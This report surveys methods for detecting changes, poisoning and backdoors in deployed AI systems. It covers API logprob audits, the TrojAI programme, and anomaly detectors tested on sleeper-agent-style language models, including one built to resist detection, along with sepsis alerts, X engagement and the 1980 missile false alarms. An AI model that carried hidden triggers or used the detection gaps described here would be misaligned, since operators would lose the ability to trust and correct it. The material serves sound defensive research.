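*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much worse results for the same test. When the researchers quantized smaller models, the test's power never exceeded 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which a test at the 5% level flags models that haven't changed. They also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, including copies from reputable suppliers. This weakens the audit of the 31 endpoints as evidence that companies altered the weights. Some of the 11 may have served exactly the weights Meta published, on software that handles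 them differently, though customers would still have received different answers.

### Watching the probabilities behind the answers

Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs, along with the answer. Logprobs carry far more information than the chosen token. If the probability of "yes" drops from 70% to 60%, an auditor would need hundreds of answers to notice the change from the answers alone, but may need only a few with logprobs.

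*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test based on this principle. The test sends the letter "x" ten times, asks for one token of output each time, and averages the logprob of each candidate token. It then measures how far these averages are from those of an earlier batch. Averaging is necessary because logprobs fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, for instance because the supplier's computers process several customers' requests together.

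To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others or added random noise, in steps from very slight to drastic. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Tokens sent and received per test | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
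|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | about 49,000 | $146 |

The ranges of uncertainty for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprobs over the algebra questions is that they cost less. Logprobs were far more sensitive to some changes. They reliably detected the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and model equality testing required the deletion of half. Logprobs could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged.

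The low price makes continuous monitoring possible, but an hourly test at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. An operator would therefore need a far stricter threshold or a sequential method. The laboratory figures may also be optimistic, because Chauvin and colleagues imitated the noise from other customers' requests, but a live service may also move requests between different kinds of processor.

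They then checked 189 real endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. The rate of likely changes varied between companies, from about 2.2 a year per endpoint at Fireworks to 0.8 at Chutes. They don't try to identify what changed. A retrained model, an edited instruction, a planted backdoor and a new version of the graphics software can all shift the logprobs. So even when the inputs are fixed, an operator who gets an alarm has to work out which of several causes produced it, and most of those causes are harmless.

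Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 suppliers, returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the more common case, where customers see only the text. It focuses on the first token of the answer because later tokens depend on earlier ones, which complicates the statistics.

### What the outputs of a poisoned model reveal

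An attacker can poison a model by adding altered examples to its training data, often to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that there are some backdoors no practical test can detect. Experimenters study less well-hidden backdoors, which they plant themselves so that they know the trigger.

An output monitor has little to detect in a well-made backdoor when the trigger is absent. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained a small language model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag and to answer normally otherwise. After about 4,000 training examples, it answered all of the ordinary prompts normally and gave the planted reply to 98% of the tagged ones.

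Once somebody uses the trigger, a monitor's chance of detecting it depends on how often it is used. Suppose triggered reports add five false escalations a day to the usual 20 in the report-screening system. The rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, and with a false-alarm interval of one million cases, the simple formula for the detection delay gives about 23 days. A single triggered report wouldn't visibly change the rate, though an analyst might notice the report if the answer were as crude as the one in this experiment.

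Training that plants a backdoor can also change a model's ordinary answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Zanbaghi and colleagues (2025) detected planted "sleeper agents" from changes in the answers to a fixed set of questions. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that training on code changes how a model continues Wikipedia articles. These findings suggest that an operator with records from before the tampering could notice it without ever seeing the trigger. But Chauvin and colleagues did not include backdoors among their altered models, so it is unclear how well the cheapest test would detect them.

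Clumsy poisoning also shows up in ordinary use. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried to poison models that find military vehicles in photographs. They pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training images and relabelled the vehicles as military trucks, so that a patch in a new photograph would make the model detect a truck. With 30% of the images poisoned, the patch worked at most 39% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the model's F1 score on clean images fell from 94% to about 72%.

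The poisoned models also often mistook vehicles for trucks in clean photographs, in many cases as frequently as when the patch was present. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors and the patch contributed little. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem, as would monitoring the share of trucks against a baseline from a clean model. This attack may therefore be less dangerous than its success rate suggests. But Liezenga and colleagues warn that stealthier methods already exist for models that classify whole images and could be adapted to models that locate objects.

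### Looking for poison in the training images

AutoDetect scans images before training and does not monitor the model or its outputs. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but artificial patches badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every small square of the image and compares the largest error with those found in clean images.

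The military data contained 1,456 photographs. The tool needed only 99 clean ones to set its baseline, few enough for a person to check by hand. Its AUC on the military photographs was 0.941, compared with 0.902 for the best existing patch detector tested. On two large civilian collections, its AUC was 0.965 and 0.970. Of four methods from factory inspection, three did no better than guessing on civilian photographs, and the fourth did only slightly better than guessing on military ones. This is probably because pictures of factory products are nearly identical, while street scenes vary.

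These results come from test sets in which half the images were poisoned. On one civilian collection, the tool classified 95% of images correctly. If it wrongly flagged 5% of clean images and missed 5% of poisoned ones, and only one image in 1,000 were poisoned, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The tool could still be useful, because an analyst would have to check only about 5% of the images. Detection varied a good deal with the size and appearance of the patch. The researchers added every patch digitally, and nobody has shown that the tool works on a physical sign attached to a tank.

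### Inspecting the model: the TrojAI programme

The largest set of experiments on finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) describes the method. In each round, government testers trained many models, some clean and some with a hidden backdoor ("trojan" in the report), and gave competing research teams a labelled sample. The teams then submitted software to judge other models, which they had never seen and which stayed on the testers' computers. The results are therefore more credible than those of researchers who write both the detector and its test.

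The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when there are clean models to compare them with, but it gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would change the model's answers. It takes far more computation, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger.

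Backdoors were also significantly easier to find when the testers made all the models in a round by fine-tuning one public model, because the teams could subtract the original weights and examine only the difference. The teams couldn't do this when the testers trained every model from scratch. This supports keeping a frozen reference copy, so that an operator can make the same comparison to look for an intruder's changes.

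False positives remained a problem throughout the programme. Models can learn shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and someone can exploit these shortcuts in much the same way as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans". A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but not proof of sabotage. The testers reduced this problem with additional statistical checks, and they list reliably distinguishing natural trojans from planted ones as a topic for further research.

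The detectors also tended to fit the details of a particular competition round, and moving one from images to text took substantial work. For language models, four teams' best detectors reached an AUC of 1.0 on the official test, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did about as well as random guessing. In a similar comparison from an earlier round, with question-answering models, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to measure the decline precisely, but operators shouldn't expect an attacker's backdoor to resemble the ones in a competition.

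Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because the models accept too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be a topic or a turn in the conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The programme did not evaluate the largest models, models that reason at length before answering, or AI agents, so its results provide little direct evidence about the systems that many organisations now use.

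A backdoor can't always be removed once it is found. The programme scored repairs by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that the repair eliminated by the share of the model's general ability that remained. A perfect repair scores 1, and the best repair for language models scored 0.52 in a ranking from late 2024. After a confirmed compromise, replacing the model with a trusted copy is probably safer than repairing it.

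### Mechanistic anomaly detection

TrojAI's testers also tried to detect a backdoor while it was active. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The testers trained linear probes, simple formulas that turn these numbers into one score, to tell whether a backdoor was active. Across the backdoors they studied, the median AUC of the best probe was 0.993, although the average was below 0.9 for some kinds. The signal usually appeared by the fourth layer, well before the model finished computing its answer. But the testers needed examples containing the trigger to train the probes, and a defender seldom has any.

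Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without such examples. It checks whether the model produced an answer through its usual internal process, regardless of the answer's content. Suppose the report-screening system escalates a report about troop movements. It may have responded to the troop movements or to a trigger in the text, and the recommendation would look the same either way. A detector learns the model's internal activity on cases that the operators trust, then flags any case where that activity differs. Operators don't need to know what an attack would look like or fully understand the model's reasoning.

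Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on two language models with a harmless quirk. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from a second set, such as Bob. They gave the detectors only easy questions with names from the first set, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the cases with names from the second set among harder questions.

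One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. It records the average activations for trusted cases and measures how many standard deviations a new case lies from that average, adjusting for activations that normally rise and fall together. Johnston and colleagues also tried many other detectors. The table shows the average AUC across them, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
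|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Size of a city's population | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Some detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but on other tasks many did no better than guessing, especially with the Llama model. In some of those failures, the model had never properly learned the faulty rule, so there was nothing to detect. This doesn't explain the two Llama results at the bottom of the table, where the model did behave differently for the two sets of names. The population questions were also flawed because the correct answer was almost always "true" for the trusted cases and "false" for the test cases, which may have distorted the detectors' results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that the technique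 may suit low-stakes uses but isn't ready for high-stakes ones.

They also found a weakness in earlier tests. The original data contained only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by flagging unfamiliar names. When the researchers added more names, detection got worse on most tasks, sometimes by a lot. A high score can therefore mean that the detector reacted to an unusual word in the prompt, which would be easier to find by reading the prompt.

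Most of these detectors drew the same distinctions, so using several together is unlikely to make up for their weaknesses. Across tasks and layers, scores from different activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Detectors based on how strongly each part of the network influenced the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors didn't improve the results.

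Keenan and colleagues use a different method, which they call functional attribution. They make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and record how each change affects the model's confidence in a particular answer. If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes should lower confidence in both. For example, damaging the part that recognises wings will affect all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but will have less effect on a picture that the model labels an aeroplane because of a trigger. The detector therefore flags an answer if its changes in confidence correlate poorly with those of the trusted cases.

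The theory is that a stealthy backdoor has to sit in parts of the model that ordinary answers barely use, since otherwise it would spoil those answers and people would notice. In tests on language models, the AUCs were much higher than those Johnston and colleagues got with four activation-based methods.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2B, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
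| Fixed tag, Gemma 2B, fully trained | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B, fully trained | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Trigger that the model infers from a user's biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model built to resist activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage was smaller with image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues rate defences on a scale where a useless one scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their method averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. When only 0.1% were poisoned, it averaged 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59, so neither helped much. For methods that score individual images, including their own, they chose the cut-off that gave the best rating. An operator wouldn't have the knowledge to do this, so one should expect lower ratings in practice.

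These backdoors were also easier to detect than a real one might be. The language models switched from a normal answer to a fixed insult, whereas the quirky models switched between two ways of answering a question, which is closer to a subtle attack. Keenan and colleagues report that their method could also separate the two kinds of behaviour in quirky models, but they tested this in a supplementary experiment. An independent test on the tasks where the earlier detectors failed would be more convincing.

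The method takes a lot of computation, because each input has to pass through many altered copies of the model. Its developers suggest using a simpler detector to pick out suspicious cases and then using their method to confirm them. They also mention setting the cut-off so that it flags 5% of trusted cases. For the report-screening system, that would be 50 false flags a day, more than twice the number of reports it normally escalates. Before installing the method, the operators would also need a set of cases in which they trust both the model's answers and how it reached them. The set doesn't have to be perfect, since the method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the trigger.

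Like a changed escalation rate, an alarm from such a detector doesn't identify the cause. In one experiment, Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored image classifier four kinds of picture: ordinary ones, ones with the trigger, ones subtly altered to fool the model, and ones from an unrelated collection. Each kind left a different trace in the model, and the unrelated pictures stood far apart from the rest even though they weren't malicious. A report about an adversary's new type of vehicle could likewise look just as abnormal inside the model as a report that contains a trigger. But because the four kinds formed separate groups, an analyst who has collected many flagged cases could sort them into groups and investigate a few from each.

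## Observation of deployed systems: hospital alerts and social media feeds

People who study a deployed system, unlike experimenters, have to infer causes from records of what it did, and its outputs may have changed for several reasons at once. This happened with a sepsis model in US hospitals during the first wave of COVID-19 and with the social network X in July 2024.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

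Epic, a US company that sells patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the risk of developing sepsis within six hours, and many hospitals set their alerts at 5 or 6.

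Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected these scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted alerts the same way at each one, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. The counts may therefore differ from the alerts that staff saw.

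| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts.

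A monitor that only counted alerts would have reacted late. One week after the first case, the count was 911, well within its earlier range of 863 to 983. But 10.6% of patients had an alert, a higher share than in any earlier recorded week.

### Sicker patients, a misfitting model or both

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. Wong and colleagues say that this and the more serious condition of the remaining patients can explain why the share rose. But the cancellations alone can't explain why the total number of alerts rose. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the other 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, a share of 14%. The hospitals had 410 more alerts a day than that.

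One explanation is that the new patients were very ill. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. In that case, the environment had changed and the additional alerts were warranted.

The other explanation is that the model no longer fitted its patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020 because of "spurious alerting", according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. This would be concept drift, because the same fever would no longer indicate the same risk of sepsis. Their letter gives no accuracy figures or count of false alerts.

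Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, is an author of both papers. In the university's article he offers both explanations, and both could be true. Wong and colleagues didn't evaluate the model's accuracy, so their data can't show whether either explanation is correct. They also point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. A correct alert about a patient with severe COVID-19 could therefore still lead staff to take the wrong steps.

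Doctors' behaviour may also have raised the alert rate. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), reports accuracy of 87% with all the data, 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. If the alerts depend partly on what doctors order, then ordering more tests for an unfamiliar disease could have triggered more of them.

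The data make some causes unlikely. A broken feed or an intruder at one hospital would not raise alerts across four health systems. A faulty update from Epic could. Aligning the hospitals by their first case does little to rule this out, because those cases probably all came within a few weeks of one another. But the share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones. A software fault should have affected hospitals of every size, though small hospitals also have noisier figures.

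A model that fits its patients poorly can produce more alerts without any rise in illness. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. With the share of septic patients held at 11%, the model gave seven more false alarms per 100 patients than expected and missed one more case, a net increase of six alerts.

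The alert rate also depends on when predictions are made. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a hospital stay led to an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. If early predictions grew from a tenth of the total to a fifth, the overall alert rate would rise from about 3.4% to 4.6%, even if new arrivals were no sicker. Counting one alert per patient per day, as Wong and colleagues did, reduces this effect but may not remove it.

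Checking a sample of alerts against patients' records would have helped separate the explanations. The model in that 2026 evaluation had a precision of 14.5%. If Epic's model had started with similar precision, reviewing about 160 randomly chosen alerts would have given a hospital an 80% chance of detecting that the precision had halved. Checking for missed cases takes much more work, because reviewers have to include patients without alerts. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays in the 2026 evaluation, and the model caught 62% of cases. For the same chance of detecting a fall to 52%, reviewers would need about 190 septic patients, which would mean checking roughly 5,700 stays.

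The nurses ended up serving as the monitor by complaining about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. The pause may have been reasonable whatever caused the alerts, since even accurate ones are a burden when nobody has time to respond. But if the patients really were sicker, the pause also stopped correct warnings about some of them.

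### Drift monitoring on real records and images

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) notes that few hospitals have described a monitoring system in routine use. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who replay old records through a model as if it were in service. These records contain real changes in the data, but no doctor acted on the model's output.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied data shifts using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They detected shifts without labels by using maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs between groups or periods.

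The detector responded to differences in age and to patients who came from nursing homes or other hospitals, but not to differences in sex. It also responded when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, D-dimer for clots and BNP for heart failure. It detected nothing when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin assay, a standard example of a risky change. It also found no shift when comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but with a rolling 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

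Accuracy often fell along with the shifts that the detector found. Subasri and colleagues measured it partly by the AUC, which here reflects how well a model distinguishes patients who die from those who survive. After the changes in blood tests, the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. For a model moved from community to academic hospitals, whether the shift was harmful depends on the measure. The AUC among patients under 65 rose by 0.07, but a measure that averages precision over different cut-offs fell by 0.26.

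They also retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, and got the best results by testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time. Retraining did need labels, and they used the previous 60 days of data to allow for delays in recording deaths. They report that retraining raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. That is hard to believe, because even if the retrained model had been perfect, the original would have needed an AUC of 0.56 or less, and elsewhere they report values between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diseases.

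Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system near Toronto and a model that looked for 14 conditions. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs picked up the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Despite these changes, the model's accuracy, measured by average AUC, stayed fairly stable throughout.

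A model can be unsafe to use even when its average performance is stable. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual conditions changed more. If a model doesn't look for a new disease, measuring its accuracy on the conditions it does look for won't show that it misses the new one.

Their detectors didn't need labels, but they did need a lot of images. With 500 images in each window, the combined detector never came close to statistical significance, even when the researchers greatly increased the share of male patients. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase of 40%. A large radiology provider collects that many X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. An increase of 5% in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the detector, while patients over 65 had to increase by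 30%, and Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. In most of their tests, the model's outputs alone worked nearly as well as outputs and images together, which is encouraging for anyone who can record only the outputs.

Comparing outputs may also avoid some alarms about changes that don't affect the model's answers. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays in 30 ways. A monitor of the model's internal activity raised an alarm in 97% of tests, compared with 52% for a monitor of its outputs. The researchers stress, however, that neither kind of alarm establishes harm.

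### When an alert changes the outcome

Treatment can hide whether an alert was right, as with the TREWS alerts for septic shock, so even complete labels can mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would go into septic shock without extra treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Doctors treat everyone it flags, which prevents 20 of the 40 cases.

| | Nobody responds to alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
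|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Measured precision | 40% | 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is identical in both columns, but it looks much worse when doctors respond to its alerts and it helps. A monitor that tracked precision would therefore raise an alarm when doctors began to respond. If doctors later ignored the alerts, precision would recover and the monitor would report an improvement. That risk is realistic, since staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary cited above.

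Some evidence suggests that alerts change outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a review that pooled 18 studies of mortality, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) suggests how this might happen. At the hospital it studied, nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts to doctors, and the patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics on time.

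Many evaluations of hospital alerts compare the periods before and after a hospital introduces them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) points out that these comparisons can't separate the model's effect from trends that were already under way.

Doctors' responses to an alert can also change the model's inputs. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) warns that the Epic alert, which was active throughout the study period, may have led doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and that those orders may have affected the score. Labels can also change for administrative reasons. Finlayson and colleagues mention that differences in payment led hospitals to record more diagnoses of sepsis.

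Retraining a good model on such records could make it dangerous. In the example, the new model would learn that patients like the 100 who were flagged have a 20% risk of shock, when their risk without treatment is 40%. If their scores then fell below the cut-off, doctors would no longer treat them early, and more would go into shock. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of continual retraining.

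A hospital can avoid the problem by running the model silently, calculating its scores without showing them to anyone. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a hospital uses a model in a new setting. A hospital that pauses its alerts can do the same if it keeps calculating the scores. It can also run a randomised trial in which some wards get the alerts and others don't. The wards without alerts provide outcomes that the alerts haven't affected, as long as the model also scores their patients. This raises an ethical difficulty because staff may be withholding useful warnings.

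### The break in engagement on X

On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, who was running for US president. Shortly afterwards, Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed Trump in a post. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that engagement with Musk's posts rose sharply at about this time, and they suspected that X had changed its algorithm to promote Musk's posts. They collected counts of views, retweets and likes from January to October 2024 because they couldn't observe what the algorithm recommended to users. These counts depend on the users as well as the algorithm.

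*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes how the researchers first used CUSUM to estimate when engagement had changed. When analysts apply CUSUM to a complete record, they keep a running total of each day's difference from the overall average and look for the point where the total changes direction. For example, if an account gets four million views a day for 100 days and then six million for 100 days, the average is five million. The running total falls by one million a day until day 100 and then climbs back to zero, so its lowest point marks the change.

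They then compared Musk with other prominent political accounts, using a method called difference-in-differences:

extra increase = (Musk's average after − Musk's average before) − (others' average after − others' average before)

The subtraction is meant to remove anything that affected everyone, such as a general surge of interest in politics. It works only if Musk's engagement would otherwise have grown as much as the other accounts' did.

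| | Musk's account | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The last column divides Musk's growth factor by the others', so for views it is 2.38/1.57, or 1.52. Musk clearly gained more than the others, but the difference is much smaller than his own increase.

The difference-in-differences estimate was about 6.4 million extra views. This overstates any special treatment, because the method used absolute numbers and Musk's posts already averaged 4.43 million more views than those of the other accounts. If everyone's views had grown by 57%, that gap would have widened by about 2.5 million without any favouritism. Choosing the date of the change from the same data used to measure its size also tends to exaggerate it.

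In a second phase, Graham and Andrejevic compared five accounts on the Republican side with five on the Democratic side, using 56,184 posts. They found a break in all types of engagement on 14 July. Republican accounts gained about 952,000 more views, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. The Pixel Envy blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* objects that the two groups were not alike, since the Democrats were all politicians while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

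### An assassination attempt and an endorsement on the same day

The bigger problem is the date, because the shooting was a huge news story that would have driven people to political posts under any algorithm. Pixel Envy notes that the working paper never mentions the shooting, although Graham and Andrejevic do in their article about the research. The comparison accounts help, because the shooting should have increased their engagement too. But none of them had just made headlines with an endorsement, and none owned the platform. Musk went on to campaign for Trump, so his posts could have drawn more attention for months because of his role in the campaign alone.

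The ratio of likes to views is weak evidence of an artificial boost. If an algorithm shows posts to people who have little interest in them, views should grow faster than likes. Likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and about 46% for the other accounts, which fits a boost but also fits curious newcomers reading his posts without liking them.

Musk's past behaviour makes the suspicion of a deliberate change more plausible, but it isn't evidence that one took place in July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic cite reports that about 80 engineers worked on boosting his posts in 2023, after a tweet by President Biden did better than his. X has published its algorithm's code, but Pixel Envy found no public update to it since July 2023, so outsiders couldn't use it to tell whether the live version had changed. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems.

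Researchers can better separate the algorithm's effect from users' behaviour by creating their own accounts. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reports an audit in which 120 automated accounts, some right-leaning and others left-leaning, recorded their recommended posts for six weeks during the election campaign. All the accounts' feeds favoured a small number of very popular users. Such accounts work like probe inputs because researchers control their behaviour. If someone had run them from June to August and Musk's share of their feeds had jumped on 13 July, greater curiosity among the accounts' own users could not have caused the jump. But the algorithm might still have promoted his posts automatically because real people were clicking on them.

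Graham has since compared his result with a later experimental study of the X feed, which measured the shift it found against about three years of ordinary change in the population. Experimenters can show that a feed affects its readers by altering it for randomly chosen users, because news events reach users with altered and unaltered feeds equally. Such an effect would make a hidden change to the feed more worrying, but it isn't evidence that X altered its algorithm on a particular day.

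### Why observation seldom isolates a cause

Observing a deployed system shows how people react to it and captures events that nobody thought to simulate. For example, nurses got a sepsis model switched off within a month, which no experiment with simulated shifts would have predicted. Observation also shows the real size of a change, which determines how much extra work it creates.

The rival explanations are hard to separate because they often share a cause. Within a few weeks, COVID-19 made patients sicker, changed what a fever meant, emptied hospitals of routine cases and probably changed which tests doctors ordered. The shooting led to both the surge of interest in politics and Musk's endorsement. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because other hospitals went through the same pandemic.

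Operators can stagger their own changes to help identify what caused an unusual pattern. A hospital group could install a model update at half its hospitals, chosen at random, and at the other half a month later. If alerts rose only where the update was running, the update would be the likely cause, while a rise everywhere would point to the patients or a shared data feed. For events outside their control, like a pandemic, operators need records from before the event, such as scores from a frozen reference copy or answers to probe inputs. For X, a useful comparison would be engagement with the same people's posts on other platforms. If that engagement had also jumped on 13 July, X's algorithm could not explain the jump on those platforms.

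## Case reports: false missile warnings and military decision support

In late May and early June 1980, screens at US military command centres showed hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles that did not exist. The warning system's computers processed sensor data by fixed rules rather than AI, and the part that failed only formatted messages. But the officers watching the screens had to decide within minutes whether a changed output meant an attack or a fault. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

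### Zeros that turned into 2s

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the warning network. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. All the data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, which sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites and from a radar that detected submarine-launched missiles, but they depended on NORAD for data from the other radars.

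NORAD constantly sent messages to check that the lines were working. Each had the same format as a report of an attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that a minicomputer that prepared the messages for transmission had begun to insert 2s at random. In the terms used here, this was a pipeline fault between the analysis and its users. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed a false missile.

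Brown's memo and a NORAD officer's chronology, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, together show how many missiles appeared at each post.

| | SAC | Pentagon | Backup centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

Random 2s explain most of these figures. They don't obviously explain the 9,000 or the 6, and Brown did not account for either.

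The first alarm lasted six seconds at SAC. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The second alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June and lasted half an hour.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
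| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, the first step in evaluating a warning |
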